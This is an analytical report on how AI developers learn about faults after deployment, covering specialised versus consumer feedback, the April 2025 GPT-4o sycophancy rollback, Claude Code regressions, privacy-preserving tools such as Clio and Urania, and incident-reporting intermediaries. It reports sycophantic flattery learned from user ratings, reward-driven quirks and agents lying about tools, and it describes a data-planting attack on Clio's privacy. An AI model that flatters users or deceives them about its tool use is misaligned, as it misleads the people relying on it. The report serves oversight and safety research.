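| Testing before delivery | How the model behaves in simulated work | Misses changes made after the test | Misses faults in work nobody simulated |
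| Tests run by the customer | How it handles real documents | Works only if the customer tests the altered version | Misses new work until the customer updates the test |
| Cleared staff | What users do and where the model fails | May not know whether the alteration caused a fault | Miss changes in offices they don't visit |
| Unclassified summaries | Patterns the customer is willing to describe | May leave out which version failed | May leave out the new use, which could itself be secret |

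The developer has full control over testing before delivery but has to guess how the agency will use the model. In October 2025 Axios reported that Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Defense Department use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations. A model that passed a test of summarising intelligence might behave quite differently when given tools to break into a network.

The customer can test with real documents. Suppose an agency checks 300 summaries, and the model drops a warning about a source's reliability in one of every thousand. The agency has a 74% chance of finding no errors. If analysts later start summarising much longer reports, the fault could become more common, and the earlier test would give them false confidence.

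The customer also decides what to pass on. Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026) relays an Associated Press report about a testing exercise with Mythos. The published result concerns weaknesses in the government's computers, not mistakes by the model. Anthropic had been working with American intelligence agencies, so it may have learned much more than the public did. A developer can lack evidence even from tests outside classified networks. When Anthropic published its August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's tests.

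Developer staff with security clearances can watch an analyst work and ask why she corrected a summary. They can also run the same document through the public model and the customised one, if both are available on the classified network. If only the customised model leaves a warning out of its summary, the extra training is the likely cause. If both leave it out, the developer may need to correct the public model too, but someone must first get permission to tell the uncleared team.

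An unclassified summary could describe the fault without including the document. A sentence such as "The model omits warnings about sources in reports longer than 50 pages" would be enough for engineers to write a fictional report and try to reproduce the fault. If the fault came from the agency's version and the engineers had only the public model, they would not be able to reproduce it. They might then conclude that the model worked properly and close the case, while the agency's analysts kept getting summaries without the warnings.

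## How specialised feedback compares with feedback from general use

Developers see the most when people use a model through the developer's own public app. In April 2025 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But these users can still miss faults that a hospital or an intelligence agency could report, because most of them can't recognise errors in specialist subjects, and their ratings sometimes reward the wrong behaviour.

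### What developers collect from the public

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Before releasing a new version, OpenAI also runs an A/B test with a small number of users. It compares the versions' ratings, people's choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Complaints on social media add explanations that a thumbs-down can't record.

Many users also let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches these conversations for faults, including some that users never noticed. OpenAI uses an AI model to find conversations in which the user becomes upset or discouraged, and to assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one,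 a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but ChatGPT's macro deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the macro and came back to complain.

Looking for changes in a user's mood works only if the user replies to the model. A doctor who corrects a draft note in the hospital's software sends nothing back to the model, so her conversation shows no change of mood.

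OpenAI also reuses old chats to predict how a new model will behave. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut conversations off after a user's message, had the new model write the next answer, and counted the bad answers. For types of forbidden content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, they correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions from OpenAI's usual test prompts were correct in 7 of the 13.

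The conversations came only from users who allow OpenAI to learn from their data. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the programming tool Codex and every conversation with an attached file. Lawyers and doctors do much of their work on files, so these forecasts probably miss many of the faults those users would encounter.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

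In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

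Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests found no problems, though none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no figures and nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Users' approval had misled the company both as a training reward and as evidence for the release.

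Users also helped to expose the problem. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. Users who complained publicly could quote an answer and explain what was wrong with it, which gave more detail than a thumbs-up recording only that somebody had liked it.

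OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It was already revising its use of feedback to favour users' long-term satisfaction. This is OpenAI's own account of its plans, and it doesn't show how often a tester's doubts have since stopped a release.

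Thumbs-up ratings of Claude have a similar weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations for signs that Claude might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. One example is a user who repeatedly sends romantic messages exactly as Claude wrote them. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-ups than average.

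Sharma and colleagues could usually measure only the potential for harm because a chat seldom shows what the person did next, though a few users returned and expressed regret about messages they had sent. A developer relying on ratings would have counted some of these conversations as successes.

### Three faults in Claude Code

In spring 2026 Anthropic took much longer to find a less conspicuous set of faults, which made Claude's programming tool seem less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

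- On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, because long waits could make the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
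- On 16 April it told Claude to write less, which made its code worse. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

Anthropic started investigating the reports in early March but at first couldn't tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use initially reproduced the faults. By mid-April, some of the heaviest users were complaining publicly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because people used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

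These faults affected quality, and nobody reported that they caused a safety incident. But like a safety fault in specialised work, each affected only part of the traffic and produced answers that looked merely mediocre. Even with a huge number of users, Anthropic needed a few who could describe exactly what had gone wrong. Programmers can often do that because they can run the code and see whether it works.

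### The two sources side by side

The table compares general use with specialised use. "Inference" marks a judgement that follows from the evidence but that no source measured directly.

| | General use | Specialised use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025 | Almost 40,000 patient visits in the first Penda study | OpenAI; Korom and colleagues |
| Variety | Almost every subject, with little depth in most | Few tasks, but with unusual documents, tools and rules | Inference |
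| Access to content | Stored chats, where users allow their use | Often only safety signals or flagged text | Williams and colleagues; the companies' data terms |
| Expert judgement | Uncommon among users, though developers can hire experts | Part of the daily work, as when clinicians check advice | Inference; Korom and colleagues |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Mostly limited to what users mention later | Patient follow-up or other records, if the customer shares them | Sharma and colleagues; Korom and colleagues |
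| Speed | Four days to begin reversing the GPT-4o update; 34 days to reverse one Claude Code change | Weeks for Penda's own fixes, months for a study | OpenAI; Anthropic; Korom and colleagues |
| Bias in who reports | Heavy users and people with strong reactions | Large customers, and problems that block their work | Inference |

Consumers who enjoy flattery can bias a model's training toward it by pressing a feedback button. A bank can't bias training as easily, because developers don't train on its data by default, but it can get developers to build its preferred safeguards before they address a small clinic's complaint.

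General use is better for finding faults that are common or obvious to anyone. Its larger volume of feedback matters much less for errors that only a specialist would recognise.

### How many reports to expect

The expected number of reports is the product of four quantities:

**expected reports = interactions × failure rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting**

In a hypothetical consumer case, people have 100 million conversations with a model about their health, and the model makes a particular dosing error in 1 of every 100,000, or 1,000 times in total. If users notice 5% of these errors and report 1% of those they notice, the developer can expect an average of 0.5 reports.

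In a hypothetical specialist case, clinicians use the model only 100,000 times. Their questions are harder, so the error occurs once in 10,000 uses, or ten times. They notice 80% of the errors and report half of those, so the expected number of reports is four. If reports arrive independently, the developer has a 98% chance of receiving at least one from the clinicians, compared with 39% from the consumers.

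The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below the first changes a single one.

| Assumption changed | Consumer reports | Specialist reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 4 |
| Consumers notice 50% of errors | 5 | 4 |
| Clinicians report 5% of the errors they notice | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Clinicians' failure rate is also 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The third row is the most worrying for specialised work. With everything else unchanged, the clinicians lose their advantage once fewer than about 6% of the errors they notice reach the developer. That could easily happen if doctors report errors only to their IT desk, or if the vendor fixes its own product without telling anyone.

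The formula also helps explain why OpenAI learned about the flattery so fast. If 1 in 100 of the consumer conversations had the fault, instead of 1 in 100,000, the same rates of noticing and reporting would produce 500 reports.

No published study appears to measure how often users of either kind notice a model's mistakes, or how often they report them to its developer. Penda's clinicians rated some of their tool's answers, but the ratings didn't identify particular errors, and they went to Penda. The percentages in the example are therefore guesses, and they mainly show which quantity a developer would most need to know.

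### What silence can prove

A lack of reports can mean that a model works well or that nobody noticed its mistakes. If somebody has checked every case and found no failures in *n* independent trials, statisticians can use the rule of three, which gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each trial fails with probability *p*. When *p* is small, this is close to *e* to the power of −*np*, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if the failure rate were above 3/*n*, more than 95% of samples of *n* trials would contain at least one failure.

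Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* to describe what they could detect. A fault that occurs in about 3 in 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

An intelligence agency that finds no errors in 300 summaries can rule out only error rates above about 1 in 100. A hospital would have to check 30,000 notes and find no missing allergies to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. The notes would also have to be independent and typical of the hospital's work. Notes from a single clinic whose doctors read each allergy aloud would provide little assurance about a clinic whose doctors don't.

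The bound gets weaker when people miss failures or don't report them. In the first example, consumers report 0.05% of the errors they encounter, while clinicians report 40%. If neither group reports any errors, 100 million consumer conversations rule out error rates above about 1 in 17,000, and 100,000 clinical uses rule out rates above about 1 in 13,000. The clinicians therefore provide nearly as much assurance with a thousandth of the use. A developer could draw that conclusion only if it knew how often each group notices and reports errors.

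Very rare faults are hard to detect even when a developer can examine the text itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a fault harms one patient in a million, a developer is more likely to learn of it from the clinic that treated the patient than from examining messages.

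### Agents in Anthropic's app and in customers' software

Few studies cover both a developer's own products and its customers' software. The best example is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examines how much people let agents do alone and how risky the work is. It applies privacy-preserving analysis to a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) from customers' API traffic, and to data from Claude Code, including about 500,000 interactive sessions.

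This comparison between general and specialised use is rough, because many businesses use Claude Code and the API's customers range from banks to hobbyists. But it clearly shows how much more a developer can learn from its own product.

In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. New users let Claude act without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Each of those is a small piece of expert feedback that Anthropic can analyse because it happens inside its own product.

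Anthropic could see only single actions and the text sent with them in customers' API traffic, and it could not reliably link separate requests into one session. It had Claude rate the risk of each action from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and moving reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8. About 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible.

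These figures could be too high or too low. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that they sometimes included human involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff might also check an agent's work later, in software that Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades were real, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests.

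The data also included little specialised work. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the tool calls, while fields such as finance and customer service made up no more than a few per cent each. Anthropic's system automatically dropped tasks that only a few customers performed, so an unusual agent at a single hospital would not appear in the results, however risky its work.

Later research by Anthropic covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but only in Claude Code. It adds to what Anthropic knows about programmers but does not fill the gap in its knowledge of nurses or bank staff.

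### When a finding carries over

A public chatbot and a hospital's note-writing tool may use the same trained model, so a fault in the model can appear in both. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in how it spoke to them. OpenAI investigated and found that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins 175% more often than before the model's release.

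OpenAI eventually traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. It applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the model wasn't using it. Employees later noticed the habit in Codex while testing GPT-5.5, although that model never had the Nerdy personality.

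A goblin in a computer program is harmless, but flattery could spread in the same way. If consumers' ratings teach a model to agree with people, it might also agree with a hospital doctor's wrong diagnosis. The hospital could be the first to see the harm, even if none of its data was used in training.

Other faults come from the software around a model. The three changes to Claude Code also affected two related Anthropic products, but not the API. A hospital that had built its own tool directly on the API would not have had these faults, so its staff's feedback on the tool could not have helped Anthropic find them. Similarly, Penda's late alerts came from Penda's software, so ChatGPT users could not have reported them.

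Chats from general use are less useful for predicting misbehaviour that involves tools. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, could be used to predict how often newer models misbehave in ChatGPT. The predictions were within a factor of about three on average, but for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Both sets of data came from chatbots, so it would probably be even harder to use such chats to predict the behaviour of a bank's agent with access to the bank's own systems.

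Developers can narrow this gap by recreating the setting in which an agent works. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. A second AI model imitated the responses of the employees' tools. A third model, asked to pick out the real session, at first chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the second model the original code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services, the third model chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI could do this because it owned the code and tools. To replay a bank's agent as faithfully, it would need much of the information that the bank's confidentiality rules protect.

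Differences in how users check a model's work can also make their error reports misleading. Experienced programmers may be right to let an agent work and interrupt it only occasionally, since they can test the finished code. Anthropic points out that checking an answer in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. A doctor who adopted the programmers' habits might notice far fewer errors, and the developer would receive fewer reports even if the model made just as many mistakes.

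Testing for a fault in both specialised and general use is the surest way to find out whether it affects both. Suppose a vendor reports that its tool sometimes leaves allergies out of notes. The developer could write 3,000 fictional consultations that each mention an allergy, then run them through the vendor's full set-up and through the same model with a simple request for a summary. If both leave out allergies, the fault is probably in the model, and it could also affect someone who asks the public app to summarise a parent's hospital letters. If only the vendor's set-up leaves them out, the vendor's instructions are the more likely cause. If neither does, the true rate of omissions could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, and the fictional consultations may lack whatever caused the fault in the clinic, such as two people talking at once.

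## How the risk of identifying a customer limits learning

Suppose the developer reproduces the missing allergies in its fictional consultations and wants to warn every other company that builds medical tools on the same model. A useful warning would describe what happened at the hospital that noticed the fault. But the hospital may have helped on condition that nobody outside learns it was involved, and removing its name may not be enough to keep that promise.

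### Identification without a name

Details that would not identify a customer alone can do so together, as in this invented notice: "In March, a children's hospital in northern England found that its note-writing tool had recorded doses in the wrong unit during a gene therapy trial." If the vendor has 2,000 hospital customers, perhaps 100 of them treat only children, ten of those are in northern England, and only one of the ten was running a gene therapy trial in March.

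Whether readers can identify a customer also depends on what they already know. Anthropic has published a case study of BannerWise, an assistant that Banner Health runs on Claude through Amazon Bedrock. If Anthropic published an anonymous account of a fault in "a large American hospital system's assistant on Bedrock", many readers would think of Banner, even if the fault had happened elsewhere.

The harm from identifying a customer varies by field. A notice about a bank's security tool could show attackers where to look. A law firm could lose a client who wanted the case kept private. In a trial with six patients, naming the hospital could nearly identify the patient.

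### Collecting, analysing and telling others

Confidentiality can limit what a developer learns from a customer and what it can share, at three points. Zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, with some exceptions, forbid the developer to collect the customer's text, as do secrecy rules on many government networks. If the developer does hold the text, its privacy rules may let its own analysts see the data only in large groups. If an analyst finds a fault, the developer may still be unable to tell other customers, rival developers or the public.

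Permission to use a customer's information at one stage doesn't extend to the next. A law firm might let Anthropic's engineers read one faulty contract summary but forbid them to mention it to anyone else. And if neither the developer nor the customer keeps the text, no later analysis can recover it.

### How Clio works

The best-documented method for analysing conversations without reading them is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in detail. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks Claude to convert a dose of a cancer drug for a named patient, and Claude gets the unit wrong. Clio would process the conversation as follows:

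1. A small AI model reads the conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. It might write, "The user asked for help converting a drug dose."
2. Clio turns this summary into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning, then groups it with summaries whose numbers are similar.
3. It discards any group with too few accounts or too few conversations.
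4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group, along with some from neighbouring groups, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. It too has instructions to leave out private information.
5. Another model, the auditor, checks each description and removes the group if anything private is left.
6. Clio sorts the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse.

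The pharmacist's problem is lost in the first step, because the summary records what she asked for but not that the answer was wrong. An analyst could use Clio to look for errors instead, but then the model would have to detect a wrong dose. The ban on proper nouns could also remove the drug's brand name, which would matter if Claude were confusing two brands.

Clio is cheap and fairly accurate. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. When they gave it 19,476 invented conversations on known topics, it assigned 94% to the correct category out of 20. People checked 200 of its summaries of real conversations and found 96% accurate. Most of the mistakes were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. A lawyer who uses a model for an afternoon could easily have a conversation like that.

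#### The privacy tests

The Clio paper counts information as private if it could identify a person, a small group of people or a specific organisation, and gives the example of a business with 15 employees. Clio's auditor scores text from 1 to 5, and 3 or more is acceptable. A request for a jingle that names the user's start-up scores 2. Text that narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people scores 3.

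That scale is ambiguous for large employers. A description that fits only the 5,000 employees of one hospital trust could score 3 because it fits thousands of people, or 2 because it fits a single organisation.

In a test on 5,000 consumer conversations, the auditor rated about 10% of the raw conversations as private. The share fell to 1.5% after the first summaries, and none of the final group descriptions scored below 4. The auditor had correctly rated 98% of 1,237 test examples, so this is good evidence that Clio removes obvious identifiers. But the same auditor scored every stage, so it would overlook any detail it didn't recognise as identifying, even one that a reader who works in the hospital sector might recognise at once.

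*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a later study, gives a reason to doubt the auditor. The researchers built their own copy of Clio and tested whether an outsider could extract private facts by planting conversations in the data. Their targets were 100 invented medical chats, mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. With Claude models running the copy, their best attack found the patient's disease in 39 of the 100 chats, compared with 22 for an educated guess. The figure reached 81 with another company's models. In a separate test, the attack recovered confidential access keys from more than half of a set of invented programming requests.

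The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With 100,000 conversations in the data and Claude models running the copy, it confidently extracted the disease from only about 2% of the target chats. But the auditor flagged none of the 163 group descriptions from which the researchers had confidently extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, often because they contained no names.

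Anthropic acknowledged the risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, commented on the attack's feasibility, and listed improvements it was considering. In August 2026 it began a pilot that lets outside researchers use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude. Outside testers hired for the pilot could not re-identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers did not consider that a researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could plant conversations. The practical risk to a bank is probably lower than the headline figures, because an attacker would need to get a great many conversations into the same sample as the bank's.

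#### Which traffic and which thresholds

The results in the 2024 paper come only from the free and Pro versions of Anthropic's consumer app. They exclude business plans and the API.

Anthropic also runs Clio to enforce its usage policy. These runs include some of the traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic's API, but exclude certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations with zero retention agreements. They skip the auditor and the minimum group sizes that restrict what researchers can see, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic used these runs to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam.

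Anthropic compared Clio's groups with the results of its safety classifiers and found that the classifiers were wrongly flagging programming questions related to security and networks. This finding came from consumers' conversations, but it is useful to specialised deployers because security teams at banks would have the same problem.

Tamkin and colleagues give no figures for Clio's minimum group sizes. They also keep the number of groups secret, because abusers could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed. The minimum in Anthropic's later study of agents, which did cover API customers, apparently counted customers. OpenAI counted users instead, and published results about ChatGPT only when they combined data from at least 100, according to Annamalai and colleagues. A Google study of its Gemini app dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations.

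Neither of those rules would protect a business. One hospital could supply 50 conversations in a morning, and 100 of its employees could each have an account. A minimum number of accounts can also be too strict, since a vendor that serves 40 hospitals may have only one account with the developer. To protect organisations properly, the developer would have to know which accounts belong to the same organisation and which organisations each vendor serves.

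### What a minimum of 20 organisations hides

Suppose an analyst may see a group only if it contains at least 20 organisations. The analyst could not see that a model misreads pressure units in 200 of 1,000 maintenance records at three similar chemical plants, but could see that it gets the opening hours wrong once for each of 20 shops, across a total of 4,000 product pages.

The analyst sees the shops' problem but not the plants', even though the plants' fault rate is 40 times as high and their faults are far more dangerous. If the system merges the plants with other users of technical records, such as breweries and garages, the larger group passes the threshold.

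| Group | Organisations | Tasks | Faults | Fault rate | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure records at chemical plants | 3 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | No |
| Product pages at shops | 20 | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Technical records in all industries | 22 | 50,000 | 233 | 0.5% | Yes |

Merging recovers all 200 of the plants' faults, but they look no more serious than errors about opening hours. The analyst can't see that three organisations account for 86% of the faults, or that the faults involve pressure. An engineer who tested the model on ordinary technical records might find an error rate of one in 200 and decide that other problems were more urgent.

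Lowering the threshold to three would reveal the fault, but anyone who knows the industry might guess which plants were involved. The developer could instead have the software alert one authorised person when a small group has an unusually high fault rate. That person could ask the plants for permission to investigate, without showing the group to other analysts.

Thresholds can also fail to protect a customer even when every published group is large enough to meet them. Suppose the report for May shows 233 faults at 22 organisations. In June one of those organisations publicly cancels its contract, and the next report shows 166 faults at 21 organisations. If little else has changed, a reader can subtract and conclude that the organisation that left had about 67 faults.

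### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects against this kind of subtraction by adding enough random noise to the results that they would look almost the same whether or not any one participant's data were included.

More exactly, take two sets of data, *x* and *x′*, that differ by one record. A method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every possible set of results *E*,

**Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ**

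A smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.04. δ is a small allowance for rare cases in which that limit doesn't hold.

#### Google's Urania

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google, applies this idea to conversations with chatbots. Its system groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise when it chooses the centre of each group. It also adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is too small. An AI model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts, and has a model write a description using only the most frequent keywords.

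The model that writes the description never receives a conversation, so a hospital's name can't get from a conversation into the description unless it is on the keyword list. With Clio, by contrast, privacy depends on several models following their instructions.

Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They report about 800 groups, with a total ε of at most 0.04, and say that nobody looked at any individual image or prompt. The sample included commercial work such as product pictures, but the conversations came from a general chatbot, and the study wasn't about enterprise customers.

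It is less clear how much useful detail survives. Tucker-Ray and colleagues write that evaluators in the original tests preferred Urania's descriptions to those of a version without formal privacy. Annamalai and colleagues, citing the same tests, write that Urania covered noticeably fewer topics even with weak privacy settings. Both could be true, since a system can describe common topics well but miss unusual ones, which are more likely to include specialised deployers' problems.

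Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, which resisted it much better than Clio's auditor had. The attack still sometimes succeeded at the weakest privacy setting they tested, an ε of 50, which is far weaker than the setting in Google's image study. The comparison isn't entirely independent, because one of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped to create Urania.

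*SHIP* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly published separate counts for each attribute. From these counts, an analyst might learn how many conversations came from chemical plants and how many involved misread units, but not how many fit both descriptions.

#### Why protecting an organisation costs more

Liu and colleagues define a record as one conversation, so Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time. The guarantee for a company weakens with each conversation it contributes, because for *k* conversations the factor e^ε becomes e^(*k*ε). At an ε of 0.04, ten conversations raise the factor from 1.04 to about 1.5, and 100 raise it to about 55. For a plant with 1,000 conversations, the factor is too large for the formula to provide a useful guarantee.

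To protect the whole plant, the developer must add enough noise to hide everything the plant could contribute. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution. The noise's typical size (standard deviation) is √2 × *c*/ε, where *c* is the most that one participant can change the count. The table applies this formula to the plants and shops, with ε = 1.

| What the noise protects | *c* | Typical noise | Plants' count before noise | Shops' count before noise |
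|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 1.4 | 200 | 20 |
| An organisation with up to 500 faults | 500 | 707 | 200 | 20 |
| An organisation, counting at most 10 of its faults | 10 | 14 | 30 | 20 |
| An organisation, counting it once if it has any fault | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 20 |

Both problems are easy to see when the noise protects single conversations, but it hides them when it has to protect organisations with up to 500 faults each. Counting each organisation once makes the shops' problem clear again, though the plants' count is then only 3, with noise of about 1.4.

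Changing the cap doesn't make the fault at the plants easier to detect. At a cap of ten, their count is 30 and the noise is 14, which is the same ratio, because all three plants reach the cap. With strong protection for every organisation, a fault that affects only three of them will be hard to tell from chance, however often it occurs. A developer could choose a larger ε to make the fault easier to detect, but each plant would then have less protection.

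### Telling others what happened

If an analyst or an engineer does find the fault, the simplest way to pass on the lesson is to ask the customer for permission to share it. Penda Health agreed to be named, so outsiders can read about its late alerts, ignored warnings and two deaths. A hospital could also approve the exact wording of an anonymous account. Organisations that handled a problem well are more likely to consent, so published cases will probably make deployers look more careful than they are. If there is a vendor between the developer and the hospital, the developer may need consent from both the vendor and the hospital.

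A developer can also delay publishing an account until more customers use the same product, or until readers no longer connect it with a date. But if 40 other hospitals each miss one allergy a month because of the fault, waiting three months means 120 more omissions that a warning might have prevented. It would be better to send those hospitals a short warning at once and publish the full account later.

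Generalising an account means keeping the cause of the error and leaving out the setting. The notice about the children's hospital could become: "A note-writing tool recorded doses in the wrong unit when the speaker gave them in micrograms per kilogram." Another hospital can act on that sentence without knowing the region, the month or the trial. This approach fails when the unusual setting caused the error. If the error occurred only with a unit that nobody outside gene therapy uses, leaving out any mention of gene therapy would make the warning useless.

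Reproducing the fault with invented data is often the best option. If the developer can trigger the same error with a fictional patient, it can publish that test and leave out the incident. Other vendors can then run the test on their own tools. But the developer can't learn from the test how often the fault happens in practice, and it has to write a new case, because a real one with the names changed could still identify the hospital.

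#### Trusted intermediaries

An intermediary here means an independent body that receives identified reports and passes on only what is safe to share. The term does not refer to the cloud platform or vendor between a developer and a deployer. An intermediary can see patterns that no single developer could. If four developers have three, six, five and seven chemical plants as customers, none meets a minimum of 20, but an intermediary that received reports from all four would have 21 plants and could publish the result.

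There are partial models for this. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) suggest that governments could collect information on AI use much as Britain's Office for National Statistics receives combined data from payment companies. The Frontier Model Forum already acts as an intermediary, though only between developers, and its agreement allows recipients to use what they learn only for safety and security.

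### Aviation and patient safety

Aviation has the best-known intermediary. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. A pilot, controller or mechanic who sees something dangerous can send NASA a report with contact details. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove the identifying details, add the report to a public database and, if the danger is urgent, alert those who can fix it.

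NASA can't fine anyone, and the FAA generally won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. So a pilot has a good reason to report a mistake that nobody else noticed. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

This is one of many channels. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers, including dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians. The International Atomic Energy Agency also has separate systems for power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities.

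American hospitals have a different arrangement. Under a 2005 law, they can voluntarily send analyses of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, a body the government lists for this purpose. The organisation compares reports from many hospitals and advises them. The law keeps this material confidential and generally prevents patients' lawyers from using it in court, so hospitals can write frankly about what went wrong. It doesn't protect the original medical records, which remain available as evidence.

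The evidence for such systems is encouraging but indirect. Stein and colleagues cite research showing that accident monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, although only in high-income countries. They also cite findings that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. Neither finding isolates the effect of confidentiality. Because the reports are voluntary, their number can't show how common a problem is. A rise may reflect more danger or just more willingness to report.

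#### What AI supply chains lack

A bank's AI agent may combine a model with instructions, tools and data that no other bank has, so describing them in a report could identify the bank. Removing those details protects the bank but may also remove the information needed to find the cause of the fault. By contrast, a report about one type of airliner could come from any of thousands of pilots, so naming the aircraft type doesn't identify the pilot.

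Aircraft also change slowly, so a lesson about a cockpit warning can stay useful for decades. An AI developer, however, may replace a model before an intermediary finishes its analysis. An intermediary for AI would have to work much faster than most patient safety organisations, or concentrate on faults that persist from one model to the next.

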